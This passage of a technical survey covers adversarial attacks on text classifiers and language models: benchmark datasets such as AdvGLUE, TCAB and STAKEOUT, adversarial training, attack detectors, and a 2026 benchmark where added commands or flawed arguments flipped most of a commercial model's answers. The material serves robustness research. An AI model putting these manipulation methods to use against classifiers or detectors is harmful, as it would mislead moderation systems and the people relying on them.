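But two of the three filters involved no human judgement. For each task, the next table shows what percentage of the successful word-level attacks dropped out for each reason.

| Task | Did not fool all three models | Changed too many words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
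| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Wang and colleagues say in their discussion that they removed 60–80% of the examples for weak transfer or heavy editing, but their figures add up to between 77% and 85%. Human annotators never judged the removed texts. Failing to fool a second model doesn't show whether a text kept its meaning, and changing more than 15% of the words makes a change of meaning more likely but doesn't prove it. The annotators agreed on a new label for only 3% to 6% of all the examples.

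For SST-2, the table shows that at least 10% of the examples were valid by the annotators' standard and at least 12% were not. The other 78% are unknown, so the valid share could be anywhere from 10% to 88%. If the unjudged texts were valid at the same rate as the judged ones, the valid share would be about 47%, close to the 51% that Asthana and colleagues found for the same source.

That estimate could be off in either direction. Requiring a text to fool several models favours texts whose meaning has changed, since any good classifier should change its answer on those, and this would make the judged texts worse than average. But the annotators saw only lightly edited texts, which should be better than average. The standard was also strict, since a text failed even if three of the five people gave it the original label.

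Annotators rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw on every task, from 53% on SST-2 to 71% on MNLI. Acceptance varied widely by attack. On SST-2, annotators accepted about 78% of the TextBugger misspellings they saw but only 37% of TextFooler's synonym swaps.

### STAKEOUT and the cost of computing

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, made a third dataset, STAKEOUT, mainly to save other researchers computing time. The dataset covers 54 combinations of nine attacks, three collections of text and two classifiers. Their attacks averaged about 800 queries per text, so attacking 1,000 texts in each combination would take about 43 million queries. Without a shared dataset, every team comparing detectors would have to repeat them.

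The texts come from SST-2, IMDB and AG News (news stories sorted by topic). The target models are publicly available BERT and RoBERTa classifiers with accuracies between 92% and 95%. Eight of the nine attacks are standard TextAttack recipes, and the ninth is Morris and colleagues' adjusted version of TextFooler, designed to satisfy human readers. The dataset builds on an earlier one that covered the same texts with only four attacks.

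Colombo and colleagues left out several attacks they had tried, because some were too weak to fool the classifiers and others crashed. IGA, the improved genetic attack, is in STAKEOUT but failed on the long IMDB reviews, and it has no successes on IMDB in TCAB either. A gap like this does not show that classifiers resist the attack, since the attack may have run out of queries or the software may have failed.

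The attacks' success rates depended much more on the texts than on whether the target was a BERT or a RoBERTa model. A team with a limited budget would therefore probably get a more varied dataset by adding another source of texts than by adding another model from the same family.

To build a test for detectors, Colombo and colleagues divided the source texts into two separate groups. They attacked one group and kept the successes, and they used the other as the unaltered texts. For two attacks on IMDB, the share of unaltered reviews that a detector wrongly flagged varied by more than 30 percentage points depending on which reviews the team had drawn, so a result based on one draw would be unreliable. The team repeated each measurement with ten different draws.

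### Splitting and recording the data

Researchers who train a model on attacked texts need to test it on different ones, but a random split can put versions of the same sentence in both sets. TCAB has eight versions of one SST-2 sentence that begins "Part comedy, part drama", all from attacks on the same XLNet classifier. They differ from the original in only a few words. If each version had a 60% chance of going into the training set, a version in the test set would have at least one of the other seven in the training set 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.4⁷). The model could then do well on the test by remembering the sentence.

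Asthana and colleagues avoided this by putting all versions of a source text, including the unaltered one, in the same part of the data. They used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for the final test. Wang and colleagues likewise divided GLUE's original texts before assigning the altered versions, putting 90% in the test set and 10% in a development set for practice.

Grouping items by source sentence also matters when calculating the margin of error. AdvGLUE's test set has 1,262 film-review items made from at most about 785 GLUE sentences, so some items are versions of the same sentence. Several versions of one sentence provide less information than the same number of unrelated sentences would. The tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups of versions when estimating the margin of error.

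Attacked and unaltered texts should also have a similar mix of labels. In TCAB's abuse data, every attacked text was originally toxic, while the unaltered texts are a random sample that includes harmless comments. On the Wikipedia data, a program that flagged all abuse and ignored signs of tampering would catch every attacked comment that was still abusive and wrongly flag only about 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing attacked toxic comments with unaltered toxic comments would prevent this shortcut.

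Holding back a test set helps keep later results valid. TCAB's training and tuning portions are free to download, but researchers must ask for the test portion. AdvGLUE's test set is hidden. Participants upload their model to a website that runs the test and returns the scores, so they cannot train on the test items or adjust the model to each one.

A dataset should also record how its makers produced each text. TCAB lists the original and altered texts, the correct label, the attack, the library, the query limit and the time the attack took. Researchers can then study one attack at a time, which matters because the attacks contributed very unequal numbers of examples. On SST-2, PSO accounts for 66,700 examples and TextFooler for 5,500, although TextFooler succeeded more often (94% against 72%). In a simple average over the SST-2 examples, PSO would count about twelve times as much as TextFooler.

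Failed attempts are worth recording too. TCAB contains only successes, so nobody can calculate an attack's success rate from the texts alone. The published rates also leave it unclear which texts the team attacked. The stated test portion is a tenth of the climate change tweets, or about 6,200, which allows at most 18,700 attempts against three classifiers. But DeepWordBug's 80,900 successes at a rate of 86% imply about 94,000 attempts. Some attacks may have run on tweets outside the test portion, perhaps including ones that the classifiers had trained on. A complete log of attempts would show which tweets the team used.

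### Scores on AdvGLUE in 2021

The first AdvGLUE results are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives scores out of 100 for the large versions of six language models from that period. The film-review columns show accuracy, and the averages cover all five tasks.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | Film reviews, GLUE | Film reviews, AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 93.2 | 33.0 |
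| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 97.1 | 58.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 96.0 | 58.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 95.5 | 60.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 95.2 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 96.3 | 57.9 |

People found the items much easier. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 87% of the film-review items that passed the filters.

BERT's 33% on film reviews is worse than guessing, which would score about 50%. The selection of items explains much of this. An automatically altered text entered the dataset only if it had fooled a BERT model and two models based on RoBERTa, and the BERT in the table is another copy of a similar model. Because of this selection, a score on AdvGLUE is not the same as accuracy under attack, which also counts the texts on which the attack failed. On SST-2, attacks flipped an average of 6.5% of correct answers after filtering. At that rate, a classifier that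 started at 93% accuracy would still have an accuracy under attack of about 87%.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies often use AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE focused on models of BERT's generation, as *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes, while the creators of AdvGLUE++ tested larger language models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on more than 50 language models, using 576 items from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++ as part of the test set. One of their main findings was that OpenAI's GPT-4o was vulnerable to adversarial inputs, particularly those based on MNLI.

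The AdvGLUE items are ordinary classification questions with altered wording, but Deniz and colleagues list them as "jailbreak prompts", a term for attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. A low score on these items does not mean that a model will give harmful answers.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used AdvGLUE++ to test LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 models. Among the LLaMA-2 models, the versions trained for chat generally lost more accuracy under attack than the basic versions, and models with 13 billion parameters generally lost more than those with 7 billion. The measure they used is

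accuracy drop = accuracy on original texts − accuracy on attacked texts.

A model that starts with a higher accuracy can lose more of it under attack and still get more of the attacked texts right. For example, a model that falls 30 points, from 95% to 65%, is still more accurate on those texts than one that falls 20 points, from 70% to 50%. As with the attack success rate, readers need to see the accuracies as well as the drop. An average can also hide a weakness to one attack. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), for example, reports AdvGLUE++ accuracy averaged over six tasks and five attacks.

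GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of how a classifier built on a current model would perform.

### What a fixed dataset cannot show

A new model may have weaknesses that the old attacks don't test. Wang and colleagues discuss the concern that a model could top the AdvGLUE ranking simply by making different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa. They reply that their items expose weaknesses common to many models, and point out that ELECTRA, which they had not used to make the attacks, scored lower than RoBERTa on average. But the gap comes mostly from MNLI and RTE, and the two models scored almost the same on film reviews. Their evidence for shared weaknesses also comes only from models of the same period.

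Testing on several datasets may not help much if their makers used the same attacks. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes four robustness datasets with misspelled texts, including AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and all four took their misspellings from TextBugger. A classifier that learned to undo TextBugger's five or so kinds of error could do well on all four datasets and still fail on other misspellings.

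Published test items can also end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an item may give the right answer without being any more robust. AdvGLUE's hidden test set reduces this risk, but only for models whose owners are willing to upload them, which rules out most commercial ones. The 576 items that Deniz and colleagues used probably came from the public development set, which has 738. The original GLUE texts are also public, so a model might recognise the sentence behind an altered version it has never seen.

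One remedy for memorised test data is to make new versions of the texts for each test. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) paraphrases, perturbs and adversarially rewrites texts from four GLUE tasks, then compares accuracy on the new versions with accuracy on the originals. A model that does well only on the original wording has probably memorised some of it. The comparison is less helpful if the model remembers the original sentences well enough to recognise a paraphrase.

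Even a new dataset that no model has seen gives each classifier only one chance to fail on each altered text. An attacker can keep trying. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of the acceptable altered versions of any text. On a dataset with one version of each text, chosen without reference to this classifier, it would score 98%. An attacker who tried 100 versions of one text would find a mistake with a probability of

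1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

if the mistakes were independent. In practice they are not, but a search like TextFooler's uses the classifier's scores to find mistakes faster than random guessing would.

A low score on a fixed dataset is more informative than a high one because, if the labels are right, it shows that old attacks already work on the new classifier. After a high score, the tester still has to attack the classifier directly. Asthana and colleagues published the code that generated TCAB, so a tester can run the same attacks on a new classifier and compare the results with those for BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

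## Using the same tools for defence

When a text fools a classifier, it shows developers something the classifier has failed to learn. They can add the text to the training data with its correct label, a method called adversarial training. They can also use attacked texts to build a detector, a second program that picks out tampered texts as they arrive. Attack libraries and datasets supply attacked texts for both methods.

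### Training on attacks

In TextAttack, a developer picks a recipe and the library runs it inside a training loop:

1. The classifier trains on the original texts for a few epochs, or complete passes through the data.
2. The recipe attacks the classifier in its current state and produces an altered version of each training text.
3. The classifier trains on the altered texts, which keep their original labels.
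4. After some epochs, the recipe attacks again and replaces the altered texts with new ones.

The repetition matters because the classifier keeps changing. Once it has learned that "spotless" is praise, TextFooler has to find another word, and the next round of training can cover that one. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, express the aim as finding the parameters θ that minimise the average of

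*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + α × *L*(θ, *A*(θ, *x*), *y*).

The loss *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, *A*(θ, *x*) is the altered text that the attack finds against the current parameters, and α sets how much the altered texts count. Both terms use the same label *y*, so if the attack changes "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", the label stays negative and the classifier learns a mistake.

In the paper that introduced TextAttack, Morris and colleagues tried the loop on an LSTM with 3,000 training sentences from SST-2. The table shows the LSTM's accuracy on unaltered texts and under five attacks. Pruthi is an attack that imitates typing errors.

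| Trained against | Unaltered | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | Pruthi | HotFlip | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% | 23.5% | 2.2% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| DeepWordBug, 20 epochs | 76.4% | 35.1% | 4.8% | 57.1% | 65.1% | 27.6% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.2% | 44.7% | 13.4% | 58.3% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.9% | 40.1% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 55.8% | 39.4% |

Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attackers strike. If they alter a share *q* of the texts, overall accuracy is

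(1 − *q*) × accuracy on unaltered texts + *q* × accuracy under attack.

The two classifiers perform equally well when *q* is about 36%, so the trained one is better only if attackers alter more than a third of the texts it reads. Training against DeepWordBug for 20 epochs harms performance on unaltered texts much less, and improves overall performance against DeepWordBug once attackers alter about 7% of the texts.

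Training against TextFooler also lowered the classifier's accuracy under the Pruthi attack, from 59.0% to 52.6%. Pruthi's success rate fell from 24% to 15%, but accuracy still dropped because the trained classifier gave fewer correct answers before the attack.

### Why the experiments disagree

In their study of TextFooler's constraints, also from 2020, Morris and colleagues found no significant gain from training on attacks. Attacking BERT on 9,595 film-review sentences produced 7,382 altered texts with TextFooler and 825 with the stricter version they had adjusted to satisfy readers. They added each set to a copy of the training data, trained five models on each copy, and attacked those models. On average, the models were about as easy to fool as models trained on the original sentences alone.

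The inventors of the genetic attack had also found no effect, while Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement from TextFooler's examples. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) had reported that adding attacked texts helped in almost all cases. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs that started from different random numbers, and suggested that Jin and colleagues might have trained one model of each kind and happened to get a good one.

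Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, explained the weak results differently. Most earlier experiments had attacked a finished model once and retrained it on the altered texts, which targeted the original model's weaknesses and were not updated as the model changed. They compared this with generating new altered texts at every training step, using TextFooler's search and their own best-first search, which can return to an earlier version of the text when the current one leads nowhere. For the accuracies under attack in the table, they ran both searches with up to 2,000 queries per text and counted the model as correct on a text only if both attacks failed.

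| Training | SST-2, under attack | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 93.4% | 1× |
| Eight random synonym versions per text | 83.3% | 60.9% | 93.8% | 8× |
| TextFooler search, once | 83.5% | 49.0% | 93.4% | 56× |
| TextFooler search, regenerated | 84.0% | 67.4% | 93.8% | 58× |
| Best-first search, once | 84.6% | 54.3% | 93.7% | 60× |
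| Best-first search, regenerated | 85.3% | 78.9% | 94.2% | 271× |

On IMDB, regenerating the texts made a large difference, and with TextFooler's search it took hardly any longer than attacking once. Ivgi and Berant also made random versions by swapping in synonyms without using the classifier. Training on these protected the classifier better than training on texts from a one-off attack, which took seven times as long. A developer who can make only one round of altered texts may therefore not need an attack library.

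On SST-2's short sentences, though, regeneration added only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Other results fit the same pattern. *SemRoDe* (2024) also compared the two approaches on film-review sentences and found no significant benefit from new examples in each epoch. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) found that regeneration gave more protection on news texts against all four attacks tested.

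Yoo and Qi tested a version of the loop that needs less computation on both kinds of text. Before each of three epochs, they attacked the current model until the number of altered texts reached 20% of the training set, then trained it on these and the originals. Their attack, A2T, ranks words by gradients and uses a smaller sentence encoder. It processed 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, while TextFooler took 17,268. The table shows how often four other attacks succeeded against BERT before and after this training.

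| Attack | Film-review sentences, before | After | IMDB, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.6% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| BAE | 52.6% | 51.5% | 60.5% | 46.7% |
| PWWS | 82.1% | 80.4% | 87.5% | 70.9% |
| PSO | 81.6% | 73.2% | 43.8% | 16.5% |

On IMDB, the protection carried over to PWWS and PSO, which take their replacement words from different sources than A2T does. On the short sentences there was almost no protection, except against PSO. Regeneration therefore explains part of the disagreement, but Morris and colleagues would probably have found little benefit even if they had regenerated their examples, because they used short sentences. When an attack changes one word in a long review, the classifier can still rely on others, but a short sentence may have only one word that matters. The LSTM's large gain on SST-2 doesn't fit this explanation. It was a weaker model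 with little training data, and it was trained on altered texts in place of the originals. The benefit remains doubtful for short comments, which are most of what a moderation filter handles.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered texts is easier to avoid. It did not happen in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, which mixed altered texts with originals and allowed only synonyms that passed strict checks. Graduate students correctly labelled 96% of the altered IMDB reviews, compared with 98% of the originals. Yoo and Qi compared A2T with a variant that takes replacement words from a language model. A2T raised BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews slightly, from 94.0% to 94.5%, while the variant lowered it to 93.1%. Yoo and Qi suspect that the language model's suggestions changed the meaning too often, as BAE's do.

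### Judging a trained classifier

Testing the trained classifier on old adversarial examples overstates its robustness. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT model on IMDB. After A2T training, BERT labelled 94% of them correctly, but when TextFooler attacked the trained model directly, it succeeded on 66% of the reviews.

The direct attacks should include some that the developer did not train on, preferably of a different type. In the TextAttack experiment, 20 epochs of training on DeepWordBug's misspellings raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 2.2% to 4.8%. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests a newer defence with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS at TextAttack's default settings. This makes the results easy to compare with those of other papers, but it does not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.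 The developer should also recalibrate the model before attacking it, in case its robustness is an illusion like DDi-AT's.

### Detecting and labelling attacks

Detection means deciding whether someone has run an attack on a text, and attack labelling also means identifying which attack it was. A labeller maps each text to one member of a fixed set *S*, which contains the known attacks and "unaltered".

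Asthana and colleagues base the idea on a guess that many attackers will use whatever is most convenient, such as a public library, instead of writing their own software. If so, a defender can download the same attacks and learn what their output looks like. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same project by Xie, Brophy and colleagues, accepts that a defender can block a tampered text without knowing its source. But identifying the attack also helps the defender learn about the attacker. If many accounts on a social network use the same attack, they may belong to a single operation. An attack that doesn't match any known one suggests someone with more skill or money.

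Their detector and labeller use three kinds of evidence:

- **The text's surface.** The program records the length, punctuation, capital letters and number of unusual characters. It also includes BERT's numerical summary of the text. VIPER's look-alike letters stand out here.
- **How probable a language model finds the text.** RoBERTa estimates the probability of each word in its context, and GPT-2 rates the whole text. "Gargantuan character interaction" would probably score as less likely than "great character interaction".
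- **The target model's response.** The program records the classifier's confidence, the activity of its internal units, and its gradients. An attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its output may leave the classifier in an unusual state.

The program uses averages and similar summaries to reduce these measurements to a fixed-length list, and an ordinary statistical classifier makes the decision. The last kind of evidence requires access to the target model's internals, which a filter's owner has but a customer usually doesn't.

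On TCAB, the best of Asthana and colleagues' baseline programs detected attacks with an average accuracy of about 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified which of eleven attacks had been used, or that the text was unaltered, with an accuracy of about 67%, compared with 8% for guessing. For attacks on RoBERTa, accuracy on this second task ranged from 57% on Wikipedia comments to 80% on tweets about climate change.

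Xie and colleagues' labeller recognised the faster genetic attack only about 28% of the time and mislabelled it as TextFooler about 25% of the time. The two attacks search differently but draw synonyms from the same word vectors, so the labeller was probably recognising the choice of words more than the search. It also often confused the OpenAttack versions of the genetic attack and HotFlip, and may have picked up patterns common to that library's attacks.

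Xie and colleagues point out that several texts from one source should be easier to label than one. If a labeller is right 67% of the time and its errors are independent, it will name the correct attack for a majority of five texts about 79% of the time. But a labeller that confuses two similar attacks will tend to repeat that error, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Detecting attacks without examples

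A detector can also learn what ordinary texts look like and flag texts that differ. Colombo and colleagues built one such detector, LAROUSSE, and tested it on their STAKEOUT dataset. LAROUSSE takes the target model's internal representation of a text, which is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and compares it with the training texts that have the same label. It repeatedly cuts the space in two and counts how many of those training texts fall on the same side as the new one. A text in the middle of the group has many on its side wherever the cut falls, while a text at the edge often has few. LAROUSSE averages the counts from cuts in 10,000 directions and flags texts with low averages.

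LAROUSSE's scores ranked a randomly chosen attacked text as more suspicious than an unaltered one 92% of the time for BERT and 93% for RoBERTa. These figures measure ranking, so they aren't directly comparable to the TCAB result, and an operator still has to choose a threshold. With the threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, LAROUSSE also flagged 32% of unaltered texts for BERT and 29% for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the false alarm rate ranged from under 10% for the adjusted version of TextFooler to over 70% for Pruthi's typing errors.

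Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, need neither attacked texts nor access to the target model's internals. They use part of ELECTRA, a language model whose training included spotting words that another model had replaced. It picks out the words that look most like replacements, and the detector hides them behind a neutral marker. It then queries the target model twice, with and without the suspicious words, and computes

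score = (*p* − *p*′)²,

where *p* is the model's original confidence in its chosen label and *p*′ its confidence in the same label after the words have gone. If hiding "spotless" makes the classifier abandon "negative", the score is high and the detector flags the review. An ordinary text should change less, although a short review with one unusual and decisive word could also trigger an alarm. Two queries make the method cheap enough for a busy website. An earlier detector, WDR, deletes every word in turn and so needs hundreds of queries for a long review. Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard only against four attacks that replace words, however, and its central idea does not obviously extend to a sentence that an attacker has rewritten from scratch.

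### What 92% accuracy means on a real website

TCAB's detection tests give attacked and unaltered texts equal weight. On a real website, attacks may be rare, and then most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose it catches 92% of attacked texts (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 92% of unaltered ones (its specificity). If π is the share of texts that attackers have altered, the share of alarms that are real is

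0.92π / (0.92π + 0.08(1 − π)).

The table applies this to 100,000 texts.

| Share attacked | Real attacks flagged | Unaltered texts flagged | False alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 92 | 7,992 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 920 | 7,920 | 89.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,200 | 7,200 | 43.9% |

If one text in 1,000 were an attack, moderators would have to check 8,084 alarms per 100,000 texts to find 92 attacks. At ten seconds per alarm, the checks would take more than 22 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 unaltered texts while still catching 92% of attacks. LAROUSSE, at its setting for RoBERTa, would flag about 29,000 unaltered texts to catch 90 attacks.

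The detector is more useful for judging accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, every account posts ten texts, and the website investigates any account with at least five alarms. If the detector's errors are independent, an honest account reaches five alarms only about 0.06% of the time, and an attacker's account nearly always does. About 63% of the investigated accounts would then belong to attackers. The errors won't be fully independent, because someone who writes in dialect or makes many typos may trigger an alarm with every post. An operator should measure false alarms among such writers before acting on the detector's results.

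Attackers can also exploit false alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that makes a detector raise an alarm while the classifier still labels the text correctly, so that moderators lose faith in the detector. It lowered the accuracy of three detectors by an average of 20 to 71 percentage points, depending on the detector and the data. Checking the classifier's confidence as well restored much of the lost accuracy. Even without this attack, the three detectors' accuracy against PWWS had varied from 55% to 94% across datasets and classifiers, so an operator can't assume that a published figure will hold on another website.

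### Attacks that the detector has not seen

An attacker can change a recipe's settings, combine two recipes or write a new one. Xie and colleagues tested the last and hardest case by leaving one attack out of the training data, then checking how well the detector separated that attack's output from unaltered texts. They did this with Pruthi, the faster genetic attack and VIPER. The better of two detectors averaged 86%, ranging from 66% to 98%. Much of what it had learned therefore applied to attacks it had not seen.

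The low result came from VIPER on Civil Comments. The labeller had recognised VIPER almost every time when its training data included the attack, because the look-alike characters VIPER uses are easy to recognise after training on them. Without that training, the detector was 66% accurate on that dataset, little better than guessing. If it still passed 90% of unaltered comments, it caught only about 42% of the comments VIPER had altered. A detector's success on a known attack therefore doesn't show that it would have caught the same attack when it was new.

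Changing the target model affected detection less than labelling. When Xie and colleagues trained on attacks against two of the three classifiers and tested on attacks against the third, the better detector still averaged 87%, while labelling accuracy averaged only 57%.

Modified recipes are probably easier to detect than to name. The confusion between TextFooler and the faster genetic attack suggests that an attack that pairs a new search method with an existing source of synonyms would still look familiar, whereas one with a new source of synonyms might not. A labeller with a fixed set of answers must also label every new attack as an existing one or call the text unaltered. Xie and colleagues hope to notice sophisticated new attacks, which would require an "unknown" label and a test of how reliably the labeller uses it.

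The guess about convenience is therefore most plausible for attackers who want quick results and don't expect anyone to look for traces of a library, and less plausible for those with a reason to improve their tools. OpenFact won the CheckThat! competition by combining and modifying several attacks, though the scoring rewarded that effort. Xie and colleagues say the real test of their methods is attacks by actual adversaries.

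### Text altered by language models

Language models have made creating a custom attack nearly as convenient as using a library. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses them to write altered texts that read naturally and adapt to the target, without fixed rules for swapping words or adding typing errors. These texts also fooled models that the attack had not targeted. A labeller trained on eleven recipes has no category for them, and unusual words are a weaker clue when the whole text is fluent.

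Detectors of machine-written text can't reliably separate attacks from honest comments, since an honest user may ask a language model to correct a comment's grammar, and an attacker may misspell a word by hand. They can contribute evidence about a group of suspicious accounts, but blocking all text that a language model has written or edited would also block many ordinary users.

These detectors face the same problem of unfamiliar attacks. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) describes one that represents human and machine writing by the average style of each. To cover a new language model, its developers collect about 25 samples and update the machine average, without retraining the rest. But an attacker with full access to the detector could make it mistake machine text for human text 99.3% of the time, though the text sounded somewhat less natural. The benchmark in *Detecting the Machine*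 (2026) tests detectors on both difficulties, using text from five language models absent from their training and text that another model has rewritten to sound more human.

*Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) uses a language model instead of a library recipe for adversarial training. The model rewrites machine-written passages to sound human, submits each rewrite to the detector once, and uses the detector's outputs to write more convincing versions. The detector trains on these rewrites, along with a few labelled examples of human and machine writing. The method also rewrites human passages and labels the results as machine-written, which gives the detector more examples of how rewriting changes a text.

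## Testing classifiers built on large language models

Most of the classifiers described so far were trained on labelled examples to do one task. A developer can instead give a large language model an instruction such as "Label this review positive or negative", followed by the text. The model's output is text that software must convert to a label, and the label may differ between runs on the same input. If a company runs the model and sells access to it, the tester often sees no confidence score and pays for every query. The instruction is part of the classifier, so a tester who words it differently from the developer is testing a different classifier.

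### What still works in an attack library

| Component | What still works | What needs replacing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Connecting the library to any model | The code that reads the answer, which must turn words into a label |
| Goal function | Checking whether the label has changed | The confidence score, if the model doesn't return one |
| Transformation | Synonyms and misspellings | Swaps chosen using gradients, unless the tester has a copy of the model |
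| Constraints | All of them, since they compare texts without consulting the target model | Nothing |
| Search method | Searches that need only labels | Greedy, beam, genetic and particle-swarm searches, if they have no score to guide them |

The wrapper needs a rule for answers that fit no label. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions and counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong. Under that rule, a moderation filter that refused to discuss an abusive comment would count as fooled, even if the website then blocked the comment. The tester should treat such replies as the live system does and report how many there were.

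TextAttack stores the model's answers to avoid repeat queries, so if the model happens to give an unusual answer, the library keeps it and may wrongly report a success. The tester should send each successful text to the model again before counting it.

Queries that cost almost nothing on the tester's own computer can become expensive when a provider charges for each one. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler needed 166 queries per short review against BERT. At that rate, and at a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per query, attacking 1,000 short reviews would cost $166. Attacking 1,000 full-length reviews would cost $1,134.

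Researchers still use the old recipes alongside newer methods. *ZeroGAR* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify items by their text and the links between them, mainly uses a language model to alter the texts. It also uses TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and HotFlip from TextAttack because the language model's changes may be too noticeable.

### Small edits against a 2026 model

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a commercial language model that answers questions about a text. Like a prompted chatbot, Jev needs no training on the task. But it returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale instead of written text, so an attack can use its scores.

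The benchmark has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as customer support and content moderation. Hu and colleagues asked each question twice and ran a full attack only if Jev answered correctly both times. They then sent the original and the final altered version three more times each. An attack succeeded if Jev got the original right at least twice and the altered version wrong at least twice.

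About two thirds of the reference answers were Jev's own stable answers from ten earlier runs, so its 93% accuracy on the unaltered questions is weak evidence of its ability. Three language-model agents that had not seen Jev's answers agreed with nearly all of them. The reference answers are still useful for checking whether an attack changes Jev's decisions.

The next table shows eight of the twelve methods. The third column includes altered texts that a later review rejected because the alterations might have changed the correct answer.

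| Change to the question | Correct answers flipped | Before the review | Median queries per successful search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | 2.4% | 2.4% | 24 |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 8.0% | 10.4% | 18 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 9.1% | 27.5% | 109 |
| Editing characters | 24.1% | 41.2% | 578 |
| Adding someone's opinion | 57.5% | 63.5% | 24 |
| Adding irrelevant background | 67.4% | 75.9% | 24 |
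| Adding a flawed argument | 77.2% | 79.6% | 24 |
| Adding a command | 92.0% | 93.1% | 24 |

Synonym swaps flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct answers, while TextFooler fooled BERT on about 90% of film-review sentences. The tasks and rules differ, but the gap is so large that those differences probably don't explain all of it. Character edits flipped 24.1%, though a limit of 500 queries per text would have prevented more than half of those successes. Changing the order of the evidence in questions that require several steps of reasoning flipped 72% of answers, but only 25 questions qualified for that test.

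Added arguments worked far better than small edits. One question asked what a complete reply must contain when a customer wants to know how many virtual bank cards they can create per day. Jev correctly chose "limit". After the attack added a faulty argument that the number depends on the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with at least 0.96 confidence.

Adding an argument to the text would break most recipes' constraints because it makes the text longer and any reader can see it. It is still a realistic threat when the attacker writes the whole text, as with a support ticket or an insurance claim. Developers who test a language model only with synonyms and misspellings may miss its main weakness.

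Across all twelve methods, the attacks flipped 46.3% of correct answers. That figure depends on a review by language models instead of people, which kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered texts. Counting every rejected text as a failed attack lowers the success rate to 32.3%. When another model labelled 52 of the texts, the first stage of the review agreed with it on 75%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.14. Kappa was 0.41 for the stricter second stage.

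Hu and colleagues also simulated a service that acts on Jev's answer when Jev's confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise asks a person. They used questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. After the attack, 41.3% of the answers went to a person, and 13.8% led to a wrong automatic action. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced wrong actions, but the service then acted on only 37.7% of the answers.

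### Separating an attack from noise

If a model sometimes changes its answer to the same question, some of an attack's successes will be accidents. The noise floor is the error rate when the tester repeats the questions unchanged. Hu and colleagues found 4 wrong answers in 2,388 repeat requests, or 0.17%, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.43%. Even the 2.4% from reordering the options is well above that.

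Other classifiers may be noisier. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts correctly, then changes its answer on 4% of them when asked again. An attack alters each text once, and the model changes its answer on 7% of the altered versions. About 40 of the 70 flips would probably have happened anyway. If the attack and the noise act independently, the share of texts that the attack itself flips is

(0.07 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 3.1%.

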